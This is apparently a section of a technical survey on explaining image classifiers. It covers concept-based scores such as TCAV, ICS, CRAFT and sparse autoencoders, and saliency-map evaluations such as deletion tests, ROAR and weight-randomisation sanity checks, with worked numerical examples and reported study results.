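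The program then takes each photograph $x$ of the class being explained and computes the slope of the logit in the direction of $v$:

$$D_v(x) = \nabla S_c(a) \cdot v,$$

where $a$ is the layer's activations for $x$ and the gradient is with respect to those activations. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs for which this slope is positive.

Suppose an auditor tests the concept "source tag" at a layer with two features. The tag pictures have average activations of (4, 5) and the random pictures (1, 1). If both sets scatter equally in all directions, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages. The concept vector then points along the difference between the averages, (3, 4), so $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The table also shows the slopes for a direction unrelated to the tag, $u$ = (0.8, −0.6).

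| Horse photograph | Gradient of the "horse" logit | Slope along $v$ | Slope along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Three of the four slopes along $v$ are positive, so "source tag" has a TCAV score of 0.75. But $u$ also scores 0.75, and its opposite, (−0.8, 0.6), scores 0.25. A TCAV score therefore means little without the scores of meaningless directions for comparison.

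Any set of pictures yields a concept vector, even a random set. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. According to *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), Kim and colleagues' software instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures. This is the better test, because with 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would differ significantly from 0.5 but be of no practical interest. Random directions also needn't score close to 0.5. If only average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so every direction scores exactly 0 or 1.

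Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that "striped" mattered for classifying zebras and "red" for fire engines. They also applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm that indicates moderate disease had a fairly high score for the "mild" grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. In a test on photographs with captions written on them, the TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture or the caption, as measured by its accuracy on photographs without captions.

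TCAV still doesn't give the auditor the share of "horse" decisions that depend on the tag. It counts a horse photograph without a tag as positive if moving its activations towards "tag" *would* raise the logit. The score therefore measures the network's sensitivity to tags, and it could be 1 even if no photograph in the set had one. It also counts a slope of 2.0 the same as one of 0.2, and it doesn't show where in a picture the network detected the concept.

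### Measuring a concept's effect on one picture

Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV can also give high scores to concepts the network doesn't use. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in pictures where the bars were red or green at random, so colour didn't help with the task. The network classified every test picture correctly, but its activations still recorded colour, and TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers.

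Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), applies integrated gradients to the concept's direction. It follows a straight path from reference activations $a'$ to the photograph's activations $a$, and multiplies the distance travelled along $v$ by the average slope along $v$:

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a-a')\cdot v\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_c\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v\;d\alpha,$$

where $h_c$ is the output for the class. This is a per-example score, and its average over many photographs is the global one. If the reference is the photograph's own activations with some of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v$, the score is simply the resulting fall in the output. This deals with saturation, since a striped zebra can get a high score even when slightly more stripe would make no difference.

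With a fixed reference such as a white picture, a positive score does not always mean that the image has more of the concept than the reference. Reversing $v$ changes the sign of both factors, so the score stays the same. A photograph of a zebra can therefore have a positive score for "dotted" because it has fewer dots than the reference and dots count against "zebra".

To compare the two methods, Schrouff and colleagues used pairs of networks where a concept mattered to only one of the two. In one dataset, objects such as dogs are pasted onto unrelated scenes. One network learned to name the object and the other the scene. An irrelevant concept should have a TCAV score near 0.5, but the scores were typically close to 0 or 1. Average ICS was near zero for irrelevant concepts and positive for relevant ones.

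However, a near-zero ICS can also mean that the concept vector is poor. For the last layer of a two-class network and a neutral reference, the score is

$$\cos^2(v, w)\,(P_c - 0.5),$$

where $w$ is the vector of final-layer weights. In a layer with 1,000 features, the squared cosine for a random direction averages only 0.001. Too few example pictures can leave $v$ pointing in a partly random direction, which makes even an important concept's score small. In the bars experiment, cutting the number of pictures per feature from 30 to 0.1 reduced the average gap between relevant and irrelevant uses of a concept from 45% to 15%.

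### Can people use these scores?

In Schrouff and colleagues' user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether an ImageNet classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group got only basic facts about the classifier, another also saw the global scores of concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape", and a third got both of these and the ICS scores for each picture. The table shows how often each group guessed correctly. Pictures are "difficult" if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether the animal was a zebra.

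| Pictures | No explanation | Global only | Global and per-example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Classifier was right | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Difficult | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Classifier was wrong | 68% | 68% | 74% |

The global scores alone didn't help, and may have done slight harm. Adding per-example scores helped a lot overall, but the gain was not statistically significant on the classifier's mistakes, where an explanation would be most useful.

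Part of the gain may have come from participants inferring the prediction from the scores alone. ICS measures changes in the classifier's output, so if every concept scores near zero, the classifier probably didn't predict "zebra". For a cross between a zebra and a donkey, all the scores were zero and the prediction was "not zebra". A participant could learn this rule without understanding which concepts the classifier uses. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that a task about individual pictures, many of them unusual, may be a poor test of global explanations.

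### Tracing a concept back to the pixels

ICS doesn't show where in a picture the concept is. Achtibat and colleagues solve this with concept relevance propagation, which treats each feature map as a concept. It runs LRP backwards from the class score, sets the relevance of all but one chosen feature map in a layer to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting saliency map shows where in the picture the chosen feature map's evidence came from. In the horse and cart example, the saliency map for "hair" would sum to 6 and the one for "wheels" to −2, which add up to the "horse" logit of 4.

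The global part of the explanation is a set of real photographs for each feature map, showing what it represents. Achtibat and colleagues choose the photographs in which the feature map had the highest relevance for a class, rather than the highest activation. Relevance and activation can differ considerably. For example, several feature maps that respond to buttons were active for both laptops and remote controls, but those for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop".

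One of their cases comes close to what the auditor needs. For a photograph of a safe, the map highlighted a band with a watermark, and the most relevant feature maps there responded to white strokes in lettering. The network could still recognise the safe with these feature maps switched off. Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of these feature maps was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, some hard to see. The same feature map also helped the network recognise pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so deleting it to remove the shortcut could damage legitimate predictions.

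However, this method produces too many maps. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) count about 8,000 for a single photograph with a ResNet-34. They compress the most relevant ones into ten maps, and group similar ones across photographs to describe the class. The compressed maps matched the features that bird experts use almost as well as the original maps did, with a thirtieth as many maps. Having fewer maps makes the explanation easier to read, but the network may rely on features that bird experts don't use, which this comparison doesn't test.

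### Finding concepts automatically

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for concepts that are spread over several feature maps. They take photographs that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops. The activations of all the crops form a matrix $A$, which the method approximates as

$$A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if three crops have activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 3), two concepts are enough to represent all three, because the third crop's activations are the sum of the first two. People interpret a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

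To measure a concept's global importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how much the class score varies. A concept's importance is the share of this variance that involves it, alone or in combination with others. If two concepts independently add 2 and 1 to the logit, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, because variance depends on the square of an effect. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept can be important because it lowers the class score.

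For a single photograph, CRAFT calculates how much of each concept is present and traces it back to the pixels with a saliency method such as Grad-CAM. When a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", CRAFT located two influential concepts in the image. Fel and colleagues interpret them as "dirt", which is common in pictures of the "shovel" class, and "ski pants", which people typically wear to shovel snow. A single heat map would not have distinguished the two concepts. But the concept names are human guesses, and any faults in the saliency method carry over to the maps.

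De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) return to concepts that the user chooses. Their method, *Visual-TCAV*, subtracts the average activations of random pictures from those of the concept pictures and averages over positions. This leaves one number $p_k$ per feature map, from which it computes

$$M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A^k\Big).$$

This is the formula for class activation mapping with the concept's numbers in place of the final layer's weights. The map shows where the network detects the concept, whether or not the concept matters for the class. To measure the concept's importance for the class, Visual-TCAV computes integrated gradients on the feature maps, keeps the positive scores, weights them by $p_k$ and $M$, and adds them up. The global score is the average of this sum over many photographs.

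For the auditor, this is a clear improvement on TCAV, because horse photographs without a tag should contribute almost nothing to the average. De Santis and colleagues also report that it matched the known answer better than TCAV did in a controlled experiment. However, concepts that count against a class get a score of zero, and the scores of different concepts don't add up to the prediction, because concepts such as "wheel" and "car" share much of the same evidence.

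### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work often finds concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a list of features as a much longer list with few active entries. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a common version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\mathsf T}(h - b))\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\mathsf T} z + b.$$

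Here $h$ is the original list, $z$ is usually from 2 to over 100 times as long, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Ideally, each entry of $z$ then stands for a single concept, even when the original features each respond to several.

If the autoencoder works on the features that enter the final layer, it splits the logit in a useful way:

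$$S_c = \sum_j z_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j) + w_c\cdot(h - \hat h) + \text{constant},$$

where $d_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction in which entry $j$ changes the features. The product $w_c \cdot d_j$ is the same for every picture, so it's a global explanation, while $z_j$ varies with the picture. Suppose a mane adds (2, 1, 0) to three features, lettering adds (2, 0, 1), and the "horse" weights are (1, 2, −1). The negative weight on the third feature suggests that lettering counts against "horse". But lettering also activates the first feature, so its total effect is 2 − 1 = +1. The middle term of the formula is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and no concept accounts for it.

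In a vision transformer, an autoencoder can process each patch separately, and the patches where an entry is active form a coarse map. Because patches exchange information, the cause of the activation may lie in other patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing an entry's top-activating pictures or patches works only for localised features, and reports finding features that are not. De Santis and colleagues add that autoencoders often miss concepts that matter for the task, so the absence of a "lettering" entry wouldn't show that the horse classifier ignores lettering.

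### Do global explanations need sound single-image ones?

Li's team started with global explanations and concluded that they can't be credible without solid explanations of single images. Their method compressed one layer of a network into a few new features that reproduced the network's class scores almost perfectly, and used heat maps to show what each feature meant. Seeing these explanations helped non-experts tell similar gulls apart, raising their accuracy from 56% to 72%. But the heat maps were not always reliable, and heat-map methods tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classifier uses them. A user could therefore misunderstand a feature even if the features together reproduced the class scores exactly.

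Single-image maps can also reveal concepts that researchers may not think to test. When the team applied a later, sharper method to a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, some maps highlighted printed characters. The network could identify some patients as infected from these characters alone. To find this with TCAV, someone would have had to suspect it first and collect images of printed characters.

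TCAV doesn't use heat maps, so their faults can't explain its errors. But its score is a count of results for individual photographs, and it improved when Schrouff and colleagues replaced the slope with a better measure of the concept's effect on each photograph. Li's argument therefore applies to TCAV if "single-image explanation" includes a concept score for one image as well as a pixel map. It doesn't apply to the weights of a sparse final layer, which describe the classifier exactly without relying on single-image explanations. People need those explanations only to work out what the features mean.

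Accurate explanations of single images aren't enough either. One of the Oregon State features marked a red patch on the heads of male downy woodpeckers but a different area on females, which lack the patch. The feature combined two pieces of evidence, each sufficient to identify the species. A perfect map for each bird would show where the evidence was but would not separate the two concepts or show how often the classifier relied on either.

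Global concepts can also be useful without concept maps. In an experiment by Fel and colleagues, people studied a classifier's decisions on huskies and wolves and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. Those who saw only CRAFT's global concepts were 1.38 times as accurate as those who saw no explanation, and adding concept maps raised this to 1.53. Neither version helped with two species of fox. The husky and wolf results are hard to reconcile with a strict rule that single-image explanations must come first, although CRAFT's concepts do come from image crops that people can inspect.

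## Tests that delete pixels, and whether maps beat random scores

Errors in saliency maps carry over to the global methods that combine or interpret them, so researchers need to check the maps themselves. Cutting the source tag out of horse pictures tested only one bright region. Deletion tests extend the idea to a map's whole ranking by removing pixels in order of their scores and recording how the classifier's output changes. A map should at least do better than random scores, which contain no information about the classifier, but several popular methods did worse in one influential test.

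### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, a program ranks an image's pixels or patches from the highest score to the lowest. It blackens the first few, runs the classifier and records the probability of the class, then repeats with the next few until the whole picture is black. The probability is plotted against the share of the picture deleted. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the classifier relies on, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. An insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

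For example, suppose a picture has four equal regions, which show a source tag, a horse, a fence and grass. The probability of "horse" is 0.9 if the tag and the horse are both visible, 0.7 with only the tag, 0.4 with only the horse, and 0.1 with neither. The fence and the grass have no effect. The columns show the probability after each deletion:

| Order of deletion | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
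|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, horse, fence, grass | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Horse, tag, fence, grass | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Grass, fence, horse, tag | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. In the first row this gives 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.275. A random order has an average area of 0.52, so the first two maps beat it. The map that ranks the tag first does best, although it would fail any test that rewards overlap with the horse.

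If both tests black out hidden regions, the insertion curve for the first map is the third row read backwards. In practice, one test blacks out regions and the other blurs them, so their results can disagree.

The area under the curve depends only on how a map ranks the regions. A map that gives the tag 51% of the score and the horse 49% gets the same result as one that gives them 99% and 1%. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) therefore also uses versions of the test that correlate the scores with the changes in probability.

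### Lost evidence or a strange picture

Like the grey squares in occlusion, the black regions can themselves lower the probability, because classifiers rarely see such pictures during training.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New ResNet-50s trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the information, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

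This makes deletion curves hard to interpret. Almost any deletion ruins the output, so even a poor map produces a steep curve. Comparing maps helps only if their deletions make the pictures equally strange, but deleting scattered dots may disturb the network quite differently from deleting a solid patch.

### Delete, retrain and measure again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with this. They computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. They repeated the training five times for each saliency method at each deletion percentage.

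The test used ResNet-50s on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), and compared the methods with two baselines that don't use the network. One was a random ranking, and the other was a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that scores pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores, on all three datasets and at every level of deletion. They also did no better than the edge detector, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 maps, did worse than random scores too, and when applied to the plain gradient or integrated gradients it did worse than a single map.

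Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than both baselines. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance across the noisy copies. Squaring a single map without averaging made the three basic methods slightly better than random.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran another ROAR experiment, on CIFAR-10, and again found that integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. Grad-CAM and the paper's own method were among the best.

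### Which classifier does the test describe?

ROAR evaluates a map of one network by training another on images with pixels deleted. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. They acknowledge that if accuracy doesn't fall, the reason may be that other pixels contain the same information.

This can penalise a faithful map. If the horse classifier relies on the source tag, a faithful map marks the tag and ROAR deletes it. The new network then learns to recognise the horse, and its accuracy hardly falls. The map would score poorly, although it correctly identified what the original classifier used.

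To defend retraining, Hooker and colleagues used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. They ranked the other 12 first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Deleting features in this order quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear model fitted to all 16. A retrained model lost no accuracy until the deletions reached the four informative features.

This result is not clear-cut because all 16 features in the data share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract it. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone, their difference is the signal. The second feature doesn't predict the label by itself, but a model that uses the difference fails without it. A deletion test without retraining would correctly show this dependence. The retrained model in the experiment doesn't need the 12 uninformative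 features because it can cancel the noise using the four informative ones. Retraining therefore removes the effect of strange inputs, but the test then measures what information the data contain rather than what the original classifier uses.

### The shape of the deleted region

The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If a good map marks the whole horse, deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a horse, and a new network can learn to recognise the outline. Accuracy then stays high after the deletion, which makes the good map look bad. Explainer networks that encode the class in their masks exploit the same weakness.

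Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which changes how the test removes pixels to reduce such effects. Song and colleagues found a different problem with the shape of the deleted region, and ROAD doesn't solve it.

One experiment compared two random baselines on photographs of 200 bird species. One baseline deletes scattered pixels, and the other deletes a single rectangle in a random place. When half of each picture was deleted and the network was retrained, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. When 90% was deleted, accuracy was 62% with scattered pixels and 5% with the rectangle. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can learn to fill in small gaps, but a rectangle can hide the entire bird.

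Whether a method beats random scores in ROAR may therefore depend on the random scores chosen. Hooker and colleagues used scattered ones. They noted that the two successful variants of SmoothGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Some of the two variants' advantage may come from deleting compact regions.

Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps slightly before running the tests. They used two kinds of blur, three datasets, nine maps (including an edge detector and random scores) and three levels of deletion. Under ROAR, the blurred maps did better than the originals in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and in 76 with the other. Under ROAD, the counts were 76 and 78. Among the unblurred maps, the patchiness of the deleted region accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

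Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blurring program has no access to the network. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR result isn't in itself evidence of a more informative map. They prove this with a two-pixel image in which the first pixel is the label and the second is random. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR result than a map that marks whichever pixel the model uses.

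The blurring results are weaker evidence against ROAR than the random rectangles are. Averaging neighbouring scores reduces noise, so a blurred map may rank the important regions better even though it contains less information. The rectangles contain no information about the network that could justify their good results.

### Pixels that count against the class

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why signed maps do so badly in ROAR. The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores are deleted last. These pixels are often highly informative, and deleting the others can make them even more informative.

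Suppose a feature appears in 30 of 100 pictures of class A and 60 of 100 pictures of class B. It is evidence for B, so it scores positively in pictures of B and negatively in pictures of A. ROAR deletes it from the pictures of B and leaves it in the pictures of A. A new network can then learn that the feature always indicates A. Cai and colleagues show something similar with handwritten digits, where the negatively scored pixels of a 7 can form a 1 and those of a 9 can form a 4.

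If the map explains the softmax probability, a feature that raises the target class's logit can still get a negative score, because it may raise another class's logit more.

Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of deleting them. Both tests in the table remove 90% of the pixels and retrain the network. STL-10 is a set of small photographs.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
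|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-scoring (ROAR, lower is better) | 79% | 89% | 89% | 97% |
| MNIST | Highest-scoring (higher is better) | 79% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest-scoring (ROAR, lower is better) | 63% | 74% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scoring (higher is better) | 63% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| STL-10 | Lowest-scoring (ROAR, lower is better) | 60% | 62% | 66% | 61% |
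| STL-10 | Highest-scoring (higher is better) | 60% | 60% | 63% | 72% |

All three methods lose to random scores in ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues found, but they match or beat random scores when the test keeps the pixels they score highest. On CIFAR-10, keeping the tenth of pixels with the highest plain-gradient scores preserves about the same accuracy as keeping the tenth with the lowest, and both preserve more than keeping a random tenth. The size of the gradient apparently helps to find informative pixels, but its sign helps little.

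The sign may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose scores are never negative. But squaring alone improved the basic methods only slightly, so the sign can't explain most of that success.

Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping pixels too, and found that this hardly distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the original comparison mixed signed and unsigned maps, which made ROAR seem better at telling methods apart than it is.

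Their second change is to freeze the backbone and fine-tune only the final layer on the altered pictures, using a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also preserves the original classifier's features, so the test shows whether the kept pixels still activate features that a final layer can use. Integrated gradients again came first on all three small datasets, with 96% on MNIST against 33% for random scores. A companion test deletes the pixels with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

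On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, methods that use a reference image generally did better than those that don't. With a Swin transformer, which restricts the exchange of information between patches to local windows, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random scores. Cai and colleagues suggest that too much of the straight path may lie in a region where the output barely changes, or that effects may cancel along it. The function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ illustrates the second problem. Both inputs matter, but they are always equal on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so their slopes and scores are zero. Adding noise along the path largely restored the performance of integrated gradients.

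The case for these tests is somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad on theoretical grounds, and when it did, they took the result as support for the new tests. But such tests should be used to check whether the theory predicts useful maps.

The MNIST result may also have a simpler explanation in pixel brightness. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the top-scoring tenth of pixels consists mostly of the digit's white strokes, which are easy to classify whichever pixels the network relied on. Scoring pixels by brightness alone might have done nearly as well, but the only baseline was random scores.

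### Do different images give the same ranking?

A benchmark is more useful if the best method on one image is usually the best on others. Gomez and Mouchère measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychology for agreement among raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Each image counts as a rater that ranks the saliency methods. $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If all images give the same ranking, alpha is 1. If the disagreement is 90% of that expected by chance, alpha is 0.1.

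The study compared 12 saliency methods using eight tests, on ResNet-50s trained to classify birds, cars, aircraft, medical images of the gut and human embryos. Agreement between the rankings of methods for different images depended heavily on the test. On the cars, alpha was 0.61 for a test that hides the regions with low scores but only 0.07 for one that hides those with high scores. Under the second test, the ranking for one car is almost no guide to the ranking for another.

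To try to improve this, Gomez and Mouchère added masked pictures to the training data, so that deletions would be less unfamiliar to the classifiers. They also replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives easy images less weight and makes the network less overconfident. For the cars, these changes raised the lower alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 but reduced the higher one from 0.61 to 0.50. Adding adversarial training as well raised alpha by 0.08 on average across datasets and tests.

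On the birds, they used a deletion test to compare four masking methods, including RISE, which scores pixels by averaging the network's output over thousands of random masks. RISE came first for about 60% of images when the classifier was trained in the ordinary way, and for more than 80% when it was trained with the masked pictures and focal loss. Because RISE won more consistently after the second kind of training, a researcher could identify it as the winner from fewer images. However, that result would apply to the second classifier, whose accuracy on ordinary bird photographs was 73.9% instead of 76.6%.

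A test can rank saliency methods consistently across images without being valid. It would have an alpha of 1 if it ranked them in the same order on every image, even if an edge detector always came first. Two tests could also both have an alpha of 1 and rank the methods in opposite orders.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In an August 2026 benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues applied 13 saliency methods to eight networks and scored the maps for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is the only ordinary convolutional network, and MobileViT combines convolutions with a transformer's attention. The other six are transformers, including two versions of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form that needs less computation.

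Of the five main metrics, two compare a map's scores with the effect of deleting pixels. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside a box around the object. Another metric measures how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly, and the last measures how concentrated the scores are.

The first deletion metric, faithfulness correlation, didn't distinguish the methods. It deletes 224 random pixels at a time and correlates their total score with the change in output over 20 deletions. The average correlations for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods (P = 0.57).

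The settings probably contribute to this. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, so deleting them changes the output very little. With only 20 deletions, correlations between unrelated numbers would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to what Nishankar and colleagues observed. They also discard the sign of every score first, so a pixel that strongly lowers the output counts the same as one that raises it. They limit their conclusion to these settings, which are mostly a software library's defaults.

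The result on the second deletion metric was inconclusive (P = 0.055 after correcting for multiple tests). Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on the ResNet-50 but −0.09 on MaxViT, a transformer that combines nearby and widely spaced patches.

The pointing game separated the methods better, but the boxes are so large that a random point falls inside one about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM's perfect scores on three networks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Several methods did worse than the random point on some transformers. For example, the plain gradient scored 58% on MaxViT, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, scored 49% on the standard transformer ViT-B/16.

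Nishankar and colleagues prefer to measure the share of a map's total score that falls within the object's exact outline, which is stricter than using bounding boxes, as the energy pointing game does. A blank map would get 18%.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin | MaxViT | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 44% | 30% | 29% | 28% | 38% |
| SmoothGrad | 46% | 40% | 37% | 38% | 45% |
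| VarGrad | 58% | 40% | 39% | 44% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 58% | 56% | 51% | 60% | 27% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 51% | 44% | 50% | 43% | 30% |

Every method here beats a blank map, but a map with a fixed bright spot in the centre probably would too, because objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph. The benchmark doesn't include such a map or an edge detector, although edge detectors have done surprisingly well in tests with planted triggers.

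### Which rankings carry over

For localisation, the rankings of methods on two different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. Knowing which methods work best on a ResNet-50 therefore helps only a little in choosing one for a transformer.

Grad-CAM also localises strongly on most of the transformers, but not on EfficientViT, even though it has a 7 × 7 grid of features like the others for the method to use. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every cell of the grid. In a check on 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across EfficientViT's grid as across Swin's.

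Grad-CAM++ is even less dependable. On the ResNet-50 and Swin, its maps were about as stable as Grad-CAM's under small changes to the picture. On ViT-B/16, their average change was 17.2, compared with 0.2 on the ResNet-50. A few images account for much of this average. In a repeat with 100 images, the median was 2 and the worst value was 523. The method divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch influences every other, which would explain the extreme values.

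Some rankings are more reliable. RISE had the best average rank for stability, and SmoothGrad had the best for the pointing game. LIME had the most concentrated scores on seven of the eight networks. This is partly because it scores whole segments, so it doesn't show that LIME is more selective. No method led on every metric. Attention rollout, which works only on ViT-B/16, produced the most stable maps for that network, but they were nearly flat, and their highest-scoring point fell on the object barely more often than a random point would.

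Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for localisation on transformers without linear attention. This is reasonable advice for finding objects, but it does not show that Grad-CAM is the most faithful method, because neither deletion metric reliably distinguished between the methods.

The benchmark also doesn't show that architecture causes all the differences. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and only one, a ResNet-50, is an ordinary convolutional network. The researchers used public models instead of training their own, so the networks may also differ in their loss functions, which can change the maps considerably even for the same backbone.

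## Tests with a known answer: scrambled networks and planted features

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what the correct map is. Researchers have therefore built tests in which they know at least part of the answer. Scrambling a network's weights destroys what it learned, so its saliency maps should change. If researchers train a network to respond to a planted object, a good map should mark that object.

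### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map can't help anyone debug a network if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. In one test, they drew a map for a trained network, replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers, and drew the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until the whole network was random. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained.

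Another test is to train a new network on the training pictures with their labels shuffled. The network memorises the shuffled labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but does no better than guessing on new pictures. Its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues reset the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and of small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They ran the shuffled-label test only on the small networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did the sharpened version of Grad-CAM that multiplies its map by guided backpropagation's. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed however many layers were reset. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, its maps before and after a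 complete reset were virtually indistinguishable. This fits the earlier proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

The results for integrated gradients and input times gradient depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps of one photograph, the shape of a bird was still visible after several resets, but the signs of the scores had changed. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.5 and 1:

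| | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (2, −1, 1, −3) | (0, 0, 0.5, −3) |
| Scrambled network | (−1, 3, −2, 2) | (0, 0, −1, 2) |

The two maps have a rank correlation of 1 if we ignore the signs, because both rank the pixels in the same order, and −1 if we include them. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation would average about zero, and Adebayo and colleagues found that it fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers. Integrated gradients therefore passes the test when signs are included but does badly when only absolute values are compared. Many heat maps show only absolute values, so a person could easily mistake a scrambled network's map for a real explanation.

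### Edges without any training

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data but can produce images that look very similar to saliency maps. The maps that resembled its output most came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed. Hooker and colleagues later used an edge detector as a baseline for deletion tests.

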